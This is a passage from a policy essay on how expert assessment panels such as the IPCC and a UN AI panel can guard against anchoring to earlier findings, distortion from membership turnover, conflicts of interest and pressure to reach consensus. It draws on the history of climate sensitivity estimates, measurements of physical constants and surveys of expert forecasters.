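| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | First three IPCC assessments | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
| 2007 | Fourth IPCC assessment | 2 to 4.5 °C |
| 2013 | Fifth IPCC assessment | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
| 2021 | Sixth IPCC assessment | 2.5 to 4 °C |

The IPCC raised the lower end of its range for climate sensitivity in 2007 because very low values were hard to reconcile with the observed climate. Six years later it restored the old range, mainly because several studies of warming since the nineteenth century had produced lower estimates. Researchers have since found that such studies tend to underestimate sensitivity, because the oceans have so far warmed in a pattern that temporarily limits total warming.

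In 2013 the IPCC also stopped giving a best estimate, which had been 3 °C in 2007, because different kinds of evidence disagreed. Pearce (2013) suggested that climate sceptics might come to welcome this as an attempt to report uncertainty properly and leave the decisions to politicians. One reader replied that a range alone doesn't show how the values are distributed within it. The reader had the better argument, because a policymaker given only the two ends will probably assume the middle anyway.

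The range finally narrowed in 2021. A year earlier, Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues had published a study that combined three lines of evidence: the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climate of the distant past, including the last ice age. For each line, they worked out how probable the evidence would be at every possible value of sensitivity. They then multiplied the results, so a value scored well only if it fitted all three. This gave a two-thirds probability that sensitivity was between 2.6 and 3.9 °C.

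Multiplying the likelihoods from each line of evidence gives a more precise estimate than choosing a range wide enough to cover them all. If three independent estimates each have a standard error of 1.5 °C, the combined estimate has one of 1.5/√3, or about 0.9 °C. A panel that chooses a range covering all three gains no precision from the extra estimates. The improvement is smaller if the estimates share errors, and much of the work in such a study goes into checking whether they do.

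### Whether the range was an anchor

In 1998, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley argued that the range had become an "anchoring device". It had stayed the same for almost two decades while climate science changed dramatically. In their view, scientists had kept the numbers by changing what the range meant and how they justified it. Charney's group had not stated how likely its range was to contain the true value, but in 2013 the IPCC gave its range a probability of at least 66%.

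Scientists' stubbornness is only part of their argument. Modellers, researchers on climate impacts and officials could all use the range without agreeing on exactly what it meant. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, summarises their case as a particularly stable boundary object, an idea that different groups can share while each uses it in its own way. According to van der Sluijs and colleagues, the concept's imprecision helped make it resilient and valuable. If so, a panel can be slow to change a number partly because too many people rely on it.

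The main reply is that the evidence had not narrowed the range. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. Feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and water vapour, amplify this to 1.2/(1 − *f*), where *f* is their combined strength. The warming is 2.4 °C if *f* is 0.5, 3 °C if it is 0.6, and 4 °C if it is 0.7. Small uncertainties about clouds therefore leave a large uncertainty about warming, especially at the upper end, and scientists made slow progress on clouds. The changes in 2007 and 2013 also show that IPCC authors could move the lower end when they thought the evidence required it.

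The upper end is more suspicious, because it stayed at 4.5 °C for 34 years. In 2006 James Annan and Julia Hargreaves combined several lines of evidence and put the chance of a higher value below 5%. The IPCC still kept 4.5 °C as the top of its "likely" range in 2007 and 2013, which allowed about a 17% chance of a higher value if the remaining probability was split evenly. Its 2021 figures imply a chance between those two. The IPCC was therefore right to be wary of the 2006 result, but it could have tried the method on its own evidence long before 2021. Most of the range's stability reflected real uncertainty, but some came from keeping a familiar way of summarising the evidence.

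Past reports can anchor readers too. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, which numerical estimates then anchored in policymakers' minds. An official who has seen 4.5 °C in report after report could easily mistake it for the worst case.

### What happened to the constants of physics

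Physicists measure much simpler things than climate sensitivity, and they can usually find out later how wrong they were. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) examined the error bars on old measurements. One example is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. It turned out 15 years later to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

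They counted how often new results fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. If the old error bars were right, that would happen about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, give the actual rate as between about 10% and 40%. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias breaks down the same study in more detail, with rates of 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties and between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%, for seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each. The extremes of that range are unreliable because the sets are so small. By either account, surprises were several times as common as the error bars implied.

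Past measurements of the speed of light show how an accepted value can affect new ones. Isaac tells the story in detail in *Escape from Zanzibar*. In 1935 a team in California published the most precise measurement so far, 299,774 kilometres per second. Three later measurements by a different method came within 3 kilometres per second of it. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4, but the correct value is about 16 higher.

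Birge later noted that eight results from this period, by six investigators using four methods, had agreed with each other about twice as well as expected from their error bars. He thought this was because an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value keeps looking for faults in the apparatus, then stops once the result comes close. Engineers working on wartime radar navigation helped expose the error in the official value, because it gave them systematically wrong distances.

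AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. If a team's new test finds that AI helps novices far more than the last assessment reported, the team will probably spend weeks looking for a bug, but it may publish a matching result straight away. The panel's new evidence will then be biased towards its previous conclusion before any author has read it.

But anchoring is only part of the problem. *Not Normal* (Bailey 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Physics results published close together in time agreed better than results published far apart, as Birge's explanation would predict, though shared methods could also cause this. In some of the comparisons, laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Even there, 12% of pairs differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, which should happen less than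 once in a million pairs if errors follow a normal distribution. These laboratories had no earlier value to copy, so they must have been overconfident for other reasons.

Experience doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence either. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found that measurements of the neutron's lifetime became more accurate over the years, but their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainty. He suggested widening new ranges by a safety factor based on a field's past errors. That factor can be large. Judging by the record that Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe, almost half of outcomes for population and energy use will fall more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast, instead of the expected 5%.

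Measurement specialists object to adding arbitrary amounts of uncertainty because it hides what the experimenter knows. A panel assessing AI risk could avoid this by publishing its own range beside a second one, widened according to the panel's past errors. It would need errors from several editions before it could calculate the second range.

### How long an anchor lasts

A simple model shows what anchoring does to a series of reports. Let *R*(*t*) be the value that the panel reports in edition *t*, and *E*(*t*) the value that fresh evidence alone would give. The pull of the last report is *w*, a number between 0 and 1:

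*R*(*t*) = *w* × *R*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *w*) × *E*(*t*)

If *w* is 0, the panel ignores its last report, and if *w* is 1, it ignores the new evidence. A *w* above 0 is justified when the old studies are still relevant, as in the laboratory example, where the right value was 0.75. Anchoring is the amount by which the panel's *w* exceeds the justified value.

Suppose the estimate supported by the evidence rises from 10% to 30% and stays there, the old evidence no longer applies, and *w* is 0.5. The estimates in the next four editions will be 20%, 25%, 27.5% and 28.75%. Each edition closes half of the remaining gap, so about 6% of the original gap is left after the fourth. This takes 16 years if the panel publishes every four years, but four years if it publishes annually.

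The evidence often keeps changing. If *E* rises by *d* with every edition, the report never catches up, and the gap eventually settles at *w* × *d*/(1 − *w*). When *w* is 0.5, the gap equals *d*, so the report stays one edition out of date, on top of the usual delay between the literature cut-off and publication.

| Pull of the last report (*w*) | Share of a one-time gap left after four editions | Lasting delay, annual editions | Lasting delay, four-yearly editions |
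|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 3 months | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1 year | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 41% | 4 years | 16 years |

Annual editions look far better in this table, but only if *w* is the same on both schedules. Publishing more often may raise *w*, because authors have less time to rethink a chapter, remember writing the last one, and can edit an existing paragraph faster than they can start again. If an annual panel's *w* rises to 0.8 while a four-yearly panel's stays at 0.5, both will be four years behind. Nobody has measured *w* for either AI assessment, so a designer should treat faster correction as a likely but not guaranteed benefit of annual editions.

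The model applies best to judgments. A panel that cites a newly measured figure, such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete, will normally replace the old number. It is much more likely to carry forward a sentence such as "the practical value to novices remains uncertain", because no single new study requires rewriting it.

### Testing whether revisions are predictable

The economist William Nordhaus devised a way to detect this kind of delay from the outside. It relies on the principle, explained by Hammitt and Shlyakhter, that someone who already knows how new evidence will change an estimate should change it now. If a panel reports a 10% risk but expects to report 15% next year, its real estimate is already 15%. Revisions to a good forecast should therefore be unpredictable, and an upward revision should not make another more likely.

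Anchoring breaks this rule. In the example above, the panel raised its figure by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. More generally, if *E* changes unpredictably, the correlation between one revision and the next equals *w*.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, which suggested that they disliked making large, rapid changes that would look inconsistent. An assessment panel has the same motive, since governments may read a sharp revision as an admission that the last report was wrong.

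The test works only on repeated forecasts of the same event, which Nordhaus's working paper *Forecasting Efficiency* (1985) calls "fixed-horizon" forecasts. The length of tasks that AI can complete has risen year after year, so its increases are partly predictable even if nobody is biased. An AI panel could use the test by estimating in every edition, for example, how long a task the best public system will complete at the end of 2032.

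A panel can learn little from a few editions about whether successive revisions are correlated. Six editions contain five revisions, which make only four successive pairs. With four pairs, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A panel would need about 29 pairs, and so 31 editions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. That would take 30 years with annual editions and 120 years with one every four years. Tracking ten forecasts at once would provide more evidence, but less than ten times as much, because the same mistake would affect several of them.

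The ozone assessments illustrate the difficulty. When the same formula is used throughout, their projected recovery date moves later in all four revisions between 2006 and 2022, but four revisions in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The better evidence of delay is its known cause, which is that the assessors trusted countries' production reports. Climate sensitivity shows another weakness of the test. The range stayed the same for a long period, which made people suspicious but left no revisions to correlate. The lower end then went up, down and up again, so the test would find no anchoring.

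### Making estimates without the old answer

A panel can't wait decades for proof of anchoring, so it should try to prevent it. The easiest way is to give each author the relevant studies without the previous conclusion, and have them write down a numerical estimate and a short reason before they reread the last edition. The panel would then open the old report and explain any difference. Structured elicitation offers more formal procedures for this, but an informal version would take only a day or two.

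Its weakness is that experts remember earlier conclusions. Every climate scientist in 2001 knew the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and anyone qualified to write about AI and biological weapons has probably read the last Safety Report. It helps to ask experts about the assumptions behind a conclusion instead of the conclusion itself, because few people remember what an earlier panel assumed about how often novices fail at a particular laboratory step.

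Particle physicists often use a stricter method, hiding a result from themselves until they have finished checking the analysis, for instance by having a computer add a secret number to the result. This removes the temptation Birge described, because nobody can tell whether the result is close to the accepted value. An assessment panel could do something similar by deciding which studies to include, and how much weight to give each, before anyone calculates the answer.

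A more thorough but more expensive option is to have two or three experts who did not work on a chapter draft its main conclusions from the same evidence. The panel would then compare the two versions. Doing this for the whole report would nearly double the work, so the panel should choose one or two chapters per edition. The best candidates are chapters whose conclusions are very important and have stayed the same for two editions while the research changed.

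Sherwood and colleagues played a similar role for the IPCC, since they worked on a separate project and had time to rethink the question. One of them, Piers Forster, also helped lead the IPCC chapter that used their results, so they were not complete outsiders. A fresh team can also throw away useful knowledge. The earlier authors may have had a good reason to reject a study that the newcomers find convincing, so the earlier authors should get a chance to reply before the panel decides. Replacing panel members regularly would bring some of the benefit of a fresh team, but it would have its own complications.

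### What a revision log would record

A public log would list every main conclusion, its old and new wording, and the reason for any change. Physics has a partial precedent. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the fundamental constants, keeps its earlier values available in *Previous Recommended Values and Publications*, along with the papers that explain them. But it released its 2014 values in July 2015, and the full paper appeared in a journal only in September 2016. An AI panel should publish its reasons on the same day as its conclusions.

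The Safety Report would benefit from such a log, because its assessment of biological weapons has changed between editions. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), listed biological attacks among the risks that could emerge, though researchers debated how likely they were. The January 2025 edition reported new experiments in which an AI system sometimes outperformed experts with internet access at planning how to produce biological weapons. It also reported that one developer had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium, but added that a real attempt would still require substantial resources and expertise. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed as a key development that several developers could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

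The wording became more serious each time, so there is no obvious sign of anchoring. But the models were also improving, so two increases in a row are unsurprising. The main difficulty is that the two full editions address different questions. The 2025 result compares an AI system with experts, while the 2026 result concerns what developers could not exclude. "Could not rule out" might mean that the tests found a large risk or were too weak to find anything. The writers also left the earlier caveat about resources and expertise out of their 2026 list of key developments, so an official who reads only the list can't tell whether they still hold that view.

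The Safety Report's closest parallel to climate sensitivity is its view of future progress. The January 2025 edition gave a range from slow to extremely rapid advances. A year later, after large gains in mathematics and coding, the report's three scenarios still ran from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration, though in more detail. Keeping the range this wide may well have been right, since a year of rapid progress doesn't prove that the next five will be the same. But almost no evidence could contradict a range that covers almost every outcome, so the log should include what would rule out one of the three scenarios.

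| Conclusion | January 2025 | February 2026 | Reason to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | One developer raised its risk rating to medium | Several developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices | New tests of newer models; say whether the earlier caveat still holds |
| Pace of future progress | Slow to extremely rapid | Slowdown, steady progress or acceleration | No real change; say what evidence would narrow the range |
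| Bias | Included | Not included | Narrower scope, not evidence of lower risk |

A log could make anchoring worse if only changes needed an explanation, because authors short of time would learn to keep the old wording to avoid justifying a change. The panel should therefore ask for a reason in every row, even where nothing has changed, and should not accept "consistent with the previous edition" as a reason.

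### Putting expiry dates on findings

A panel can also set a date on which each finding lapses unless someone has reviewed it again. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes the recommended values of physical constants as temporary, and each new set from CODATA replaces the old one entirely. An AI panel could go further by setting earlier dates for fast-moving findings, for example six months for the coding tasks that AI agents can finish and three years for the weaknesses of pre-release tests.

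Expiry dates are especially useful for conclusions that nobody is eager to reopen, because they schedule a review. They are less useful if reviewers only change the date, so to renew a finding, an author should have to search for new studies, name the most important one and explain why it did or didn't change the conclusion.

People may misread an expired finding as a false one. If the panel lost its funding or missed a deadline, a company could argue that a lapsed warning no longer counted. Each finding should therefore carry a note saying that after its expiry date it is still the panel's last judgment, but that nobody has checked it against newer evidence. Regulators should also avoid writing rules that automatically stop applying when a finding expires.

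There is little direct evidence on how well any of these remedies works in an assessment panel. Blind estimates and a log take so little effort that a new panel should adopt both from its first edition, when there is no old conclusion to defend. Later, it could have a fresh team and the regular authors each draft the same chapter, and publish both drafts. Comparing them would give outsiders a rough idea of how strongly the last report had influenced the regular authors.

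## Renewing the panel without mistaking new members for new evidence

New members can make it easier for a panel to revise an old conclusion, because they have no earlier text to defend. But part of a change in the panel's average view may come only from the change in membership. An official who mistakes this composition effect for new evidence may tighten or relax a rule when nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

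### Why membership changes

Some departures are scheduled, because terms expire. Others come from illness, overwork or disagreement. Governments also influence who arrives, through nominations and votes.

Companies also recruit experts. Four of the UN panel's 40 members already have their main jobs at large US technology firms. If each of the other 36 had a 5% chance per year of joining such a firm, about five would do so within a three-year term. That would more than double the number in such jobs, even if nobody had decided to change the panel's makeup.

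Members often leave for reasons connected with their views of the risk. A member who finds the reports too mild may resign in protest, and one who expects AI to transform the economy soon has more reason to join a company building it. Those who leave are therefore unlikely to be a random sample of the panel.

A panel with too little turnover keeps defending its old conclusions and misses new fields. When turnover is too high, nobody remembers why the panel rejected a study or chose a definition, and governments can easily change a conclusion by changing the members. The US government was suspected of this when it dismissed 11 members of its biosecurity board in 2014.

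### Separating changed minds from changed members

For two panels of equal size, simple arithmetic divides the change in the average into two parts:

Change in average = *s* × (stayers' change) + (1 − *s*) × (joiners' average − leavers' average)

Here *s* is the share of members who stay. The first part comes from people who changed their minds, and the second from replacing members. Suppose a 40-member panel estimates the probability of some serious AI accident within ten years, and half its members leave.

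| Group | Members | Last edition | This edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| Leavers | 20 | 5% | – |
| Joiners | 20 | – | 20% |
| Whole panel | 40 | 7.5% | 15% |

The panel's average doubles although nobody has changed their mind. The first part of the formula is 0.5 × 0, so the whole increase comes from the second part, which is 0.5 × (20 − 5), or 7.5 points. A headline such as "experts double their estimate of AI risk" would be accurate about the panel's average, but no member of the panel has doubled their estimate.

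Turnover can also hide a real change in opinion. Suppose half the panel stays and raises its average estimate from 10% to 20%, while the other half, who averaged 20%, are replaced by new members who average 10%. The panel's average is 15% both times. Officials would see no change, even though the members who had followed the evidence throughout now thought the risk was twice as high.

Replacing members can shift a panel's average by chance even when selection is fair. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of *σ*, a share *s* of the *n* members stays, and joiners and leavers are drawn at random from the same pool, the average typically shifts by *σ* × √(2(1 − *s*)/*n*). With 40 members, half of them replaced, and a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 2.4 points. The 7.5-point rise in the example is about three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The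 selectors probably chose joiners whose views differed from those of the leavers, whether or not they meant to.

But a composition effect isn't necessarily a mistake. The joiners may have read new studies that the stayers were too anchored to take seriously, and the leavers might have raised their own estimates if they had stayed. The panel can find out by asking the leavers to read the new evidence and answer the same questions again. If their average had risen from 5% to 8%, then 1.5 points of the panel's 7.5-point rise would have come from people changing their minds and the other 6 from the change in membership. This would take each leaver perhaps an afternoon, which is less work than any other safeguard requires.

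### What economists learned from their forecasters

Economists have long faced this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions about the US economy since 1968. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, warned that people who track the survey's average confuse changes in forecasters' expectations with changes in who the forecasters are. They recommended following individual forecasters instead. For example, nearly all of those who answered both before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 lowered their growth forecasts, but some became more certain and others less, a difference that an average would have hidden.

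For anyone who still wants an average, Engelberg and colleagues suggested using a group with fixed membership. Keeping only the people who answered both times would discard everyone else's answers. *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?* (Clements, 2021) describes their alternative, which keeps everyone who answered either time and bounds the missing answers by assuming that nobody's answer changed more than those of the people who answered twice.

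In the 40-member example, suppose the stayers' average remains at 10%, but their individual changes range from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 4. If the 20 leavers and 20 joiners each changed by an amount within that range, the average change in opinion across all 60 people would lie between a fall of 1.3 points and a rise of 2.7, well below the panel's rise of 7.5.

Clements thinks the method is reasonable but says it treats a first-time respondent like a regular one who missed a round. The bounds may also be too narrow if the missing people differ systematically from the rest. An AI expert who resigned in alarm might have changed their answer by 30 points, and the answers from the people who stayed would not show it.

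The American survey is about the size of the UN panel, so it is a useful guide to turnover. Between 1991 and 2014 it averaged 39.3 respondents, with about 1.4 joining and 1.4 leaving each quarter. At that rate, roughly 17 people would leave in three years, or more than two-fifths of the panel. The group would change little from one quarter to the next, but surveys three years apart would have rather different respondents.

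Newcomers may also need time to learn. Clements found that new forecasters gave less accurate probabilities for inflation than established ones, although not for economic growth. Those who left also did worse on inflation, but that difference was no longer clear after allowing for lasting differences between individuals. This is fairly weak evidence about AI experts, who face different questions. Still, a practice round for new members would take little effort and could help, since many scientists have never had to state a probability in their work.

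Turnover tends to be worst in times of stress, when officials most want to know whether the risk has grown. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, studied the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasters. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since it began, but over half do not take part regularly, and the group is least stable when the economy is under stress.

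Johnson and colleagues estimate what an absent forecaster would probably have said from the answers of forecasters who have tended to make similar errors. Over nearly 25 years of data, this method predicted inflation better than a simple average did. An AI panel with three or four editions has far too little history to use it, but the panel can watch for a related problem they describe, where departures change how uncertain a group looks. If 38 members put a risk at 10% and two put it at 60%, the panel will look unanimous once those two leave.

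### Surveys of AI experts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, recruits a fresh sample of researchers for each survey. According to its *FAQ*, it ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who had published at leading AI venues and keeping almost all of the questions identical. It asks respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

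The change in who was surveyed doesn't appear to explain the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. The team had widened its invitations from two venues to six, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. But in the journal version of the same paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two venues had opinions very similar to everyone else's. The response rate also hardly changed, from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023.

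A change in where respondents studied can't explain the whole 13-year drop. Respondents who took their first degrees in Asia expected the milestone about 11 years earlier than the others did. Even if the sample had gone from including none of them to including only them, that would account for only about 11 years of the drop. Most likely, researchers changed their minds during a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

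Drawing a new sample for each survey works well for describing a whole profession, but it cannot show which people changed their minds. A 13-year shift in forecasts could mean that most researchers changed theirs a little or that a minority changed theirs a lot. It could also mean that younger researchers with shorter forecasts entered the field.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In the summer of 2025, and again about nine months later, the institute asked them how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

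The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The small average increases hid larger individual changes in both directions, which a fresh sample could not have revealed.

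This comparison leaves out roughly a third of the panel. If all the missing people had moved by a full point in the same direction, the average across the whole panel would have fallen by about 0.2 or risen by about 0.5, depending on the direction. That is an extreme assumption, so the rise is probably real, but the institute should publish such bounds as people drop out.

The two projects' dates should not be compared, because the surveys asked different groups about different things. AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers about every task, including physical ones. The institute surveyed a group that included economists and policy specialists, and its definition of artificial general intelligence covered only occupations that are mainly non-physical. In 2026 the institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence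 exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. That this date is later than AI Impacts' 2047 estimate from 2023 does not show that experts became more cautious. The institute also gave no earlier date from its own panel, so its 2050 figure is not yet part of a trend.

Questioning the same people repeatedly also has drawbacks, because some drop out and those who remain may remember their earlier answers and stick to them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York limits these problems in its consumer survey by keeping each respondent for no more than 12 months, with old and new respondents overlapping.

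An AI assessment that commissioned surveys could put the same question to returning and new experts in the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the median expert on its panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Asking those experts and a new group the same question in 2027 would show whether the two groups agreed and whether the first group had changed its estimate.

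### Who has written the IPCC's reports

The IPCC chooses new author teams for every assessment, so it has decades of experience with turnover. When it selected 721 experts for its sixth assessment in 2018, it announced that 53% were new to the process. That makes *s* about 0.47, close to the value in the 40-member example. The IPCC also reported that 44% of the experts came from developing countries or countries with economies in transition, and 33% were women.

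The early reports had a much narrower group of authors. In 2018 Miriam Gay-Antaki and Diana Liverman found that women's share of authors had risen from less than 5% in 1990 to just over 20% in the assessments they treated as most recent. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar reported in 2011 that 45% of countries had never had an author.

Recruiting experts from more countries does not guarantee a wider range of views. In 2016, Esteve Corbera and colleagues studied who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on mitigation. Universities in the United States and Britain dominated the authors' training, and a small number of authors regularly wrote papers together. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, while scholars from the humanities were almost absent. The researchers therefore doubted that adding authors from more countries would bring in as many new perspectives as people had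 assumed.

The report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. That is a broad range for a group this size, but if many of the members trained in the same few departments, their judgments will be more alike than their nationalities suggest. The panel should publish where its members trained and who funds their research, as well as where they come from.

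These studies count authors but do not measure how turnover changed the IPCC's findings. Nobody can apply the formula to past assessments, because the IPCC does not publish its authors' individual estimates. An AI panel could make the formula usable from the start by recording members' private answers to a few core questions and publishing separate averages for members who stay, leave and join.

### Replacing members in stages

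The terms of all 40 members of the UN panel run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026). If the General Assembly then appointed 40 new people, there would be no stayers (*s* = 0), and nobody could tell how much of any change in the panel's judgments came from evidence. The new members might also have only a few months to produce their first annual report, as the current members did.

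The main alternative is to replace 13 or 14 members every year. The table assumes the same standard deviation as before, 15 points, and random selection from one pool.

| | All 40 every three years | About a third every year |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers from one edition to the next | 40 in two years, 0 in the third | 26 or 27 |
| Typical chance swing in the average | None in two years, 3.4 points in the third | About 1.9 points each year |
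| Experience | Everyone starts together | Always a mix of new and experienced members |
| Rounds of appointments | One every three years | One every year |

Replacing members in stages doesn't reduce the total drift. After three years, all 40 seats have new members either way, and three independent swings of 1.9 points typically add up to the same 3.4. But staging ensures that at least 26 people answer the questions in both of any two consecutive editions, so the panel can measure the composition effect each time and subtract it. Small errors in those measurements will still accumulate, as they do in a chain of linked tests.

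Staged replacement also protects the panel from capture. A coalition of governments that disliked its findings could replace at most a third of the members in one year, and outsiders would have time to notice. But staging would also cause a political fight over appointments every year instead of every third year, and members might soften a finding while their colleagues' replacements were under discussion. Capture is a much worse danger, because a panel that has lost all its members at once may never recover its old standards.

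The General Assembly could start the rotation by letting 13 members leave in February 2029 and extending the others' terms, 13 by one year and 14 by two. Drawing lots within each region would prevent governments from keeping only the members they liked. Alternatively, the Assembly could appoint 40 new people in 2029 for terms of one, two or three years. That would need no extensions, but the panel would lose continuity when it mattered most, and a one-year term is barely long enough to learn the job. The co-chairs' terms should also end in different years.

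Allowing a second term keeps good people on the panel, but it gives members who want one a reason to please the governments that will vote on it. Members could instead serve a single four-year term, with ten seats falling vacant each year, so that three-quarters of the panel would stay from one edition to the next. Four years is still short enough to prevent members from defending the same text for their whole careers.

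### Choosing members and handling their conflicts

Before each round of appointments, the panel should publish a list of the skills it will lack once departing members have left. If the only two people who understand biological risk are leaving, governments need to know before they nominate another computer scientist. Scientists outside the panel could check that nominees are competent, and governments could then choose among those who pass, taking region and gender into account. The current members come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations, so the pool doesn't need to be narrow.

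The selectors should not ask nominees how dangerous they think AI is. If they filled seats according to opinion, the panel's average would only reflect how they had divided the seats. However, they can't ignore opinions entirely, since a field's leading experts may have learned from the same few people. It is better to recruit from several disciplines and communities, then record the new members' views once they are appointed.

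The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy distinguishes bias from conflicts of interest. A strong belief from which someone gains nothing may be a bias, which a team can balance by including people who disagree. A conflict of interest arises when a professional, financial or other interest could impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. By this standard, publicly warning about extinction does not by itself give a scientist a conflict of interest, but owning shares in an AI company does.

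Employment is the most visible conflict of interest, but not the only one. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that industry pays for much of AI research, which steers it towards commercial uses. A professor may depend on a company for grants, free computing power or jobs for students. Members should disclose all of these, along with shares and consulting work, and update the list every year. The General Assembly's limit of two members per affiliation doesn't solve the problem, because it would still allow 20 companies to have a seat each.

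Company researchers on the panel understand how developers build and test advanced systems, and they can spot a technically absurd claim before it reaches a government. Without them, the panel would also find it harder to judge whether a safeguard is practical. For similar reasons, the ozone treaty's technology panel has used industry experts for decades.

The case against seating company researchers is stronger for AI than it was for ozone. Outsiders can't check what these members say about unreleased systems the way they could check claims about ozone against air samples. Some firms that employ UN panel members have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Confidentiality agreements may also stop company researchers from sharing the information that makes them valuable to the panel. A member who knows from unpublished tests that a draft sentence is wrong may have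 to choose between staying silent and breaking a contract.

Conflict-of-interest rules need to cover drafting teams as well as the whole panel, because these small teams write much of the text and a few members can sway them more easily. If four of 40 panel members each shaded their estimates down by 10 points, the panel's average would fall by one point. If three of those four sat on a drafting team of eight, that team's average would fall by almost four points. They could have more influence by deciding which studies to discuss.

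On balance, a panel should seat a few company researchers for their engineering judgment, not in the hope of learning secrets. These members should not lead a chapter on the risks of advanced systems or help word a finding about their employer or its direct competitors. Each employer should promise in writing not to review the member's contributions or punish dissent. The panel can get evidence about a particular company's models without giving its staff seats, by questioning them as witnesses and publishing their answers.

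The rules must also cover people who change jobs during a term. A member who starts negotiating a job with an AI company should tell the co-chairs at once and withdraw from findings that affect it. If the member takes the job and the panel already has its full number of company researchers, the member should give up the seat. Someone from the same discipline could fill it for the rest of the term, so that a company's hiring decision doesn't change the balance of the panel.

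## Reporting disagreement and severe outcomes under pressure to agree

Even a panel of well-chosen, independent members can publish less than its members know. Governments can remove findings during line-by-line approval, but scientists also leave out information to produce a text that all of them will sign. Consensus pressure is any incentive to report only what every member, or every government, will accept.

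### How drafting together loses information

Some disagreement goes unreported because members of a drafting team defer to specialists. Few people have deep knowledge of both AI and a field such as biological weapons, as participants said at Jackson and colleagues' workshop on AI risk modelling. When the team reaches a paragraph on that subject, most members will sensibly follow the one or two colleagues who know it best. Readers will then think that eight people reached the same judgment, when most of them were relying on one or two.

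Members may also fear looking alarmist. In 1978 John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate and raise the sea by several metres. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalled that people treated the scientists who called Mercer's paper alarmist as more authoritative. He also suspected that scientists who preached caution were more successful at winning research money. This is one man's impression, but others share it. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, told Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues that every IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities (*Climate change prediction*, 2013).

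A team can lose even more by dropping whatever it can't agree on. Eight members might think an attack by AI agents could cost up to $10 billion, while two think it could cost up to $200 billion. All ten can sign "losses could reach $10 billion", but only two can sign the higher figure. If every sentence needs unanimous support, the report will give the lowest maximum that any member proposed, even if nobody is timid or dishonest. Readers will probably take that figure for the worst case.

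Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues studied assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet in their book *Discerning Experts* (2019). They describe how strongly assessment authors feel they should speak with one voice.

### The ice sheet missing from the 2007 sea-level range

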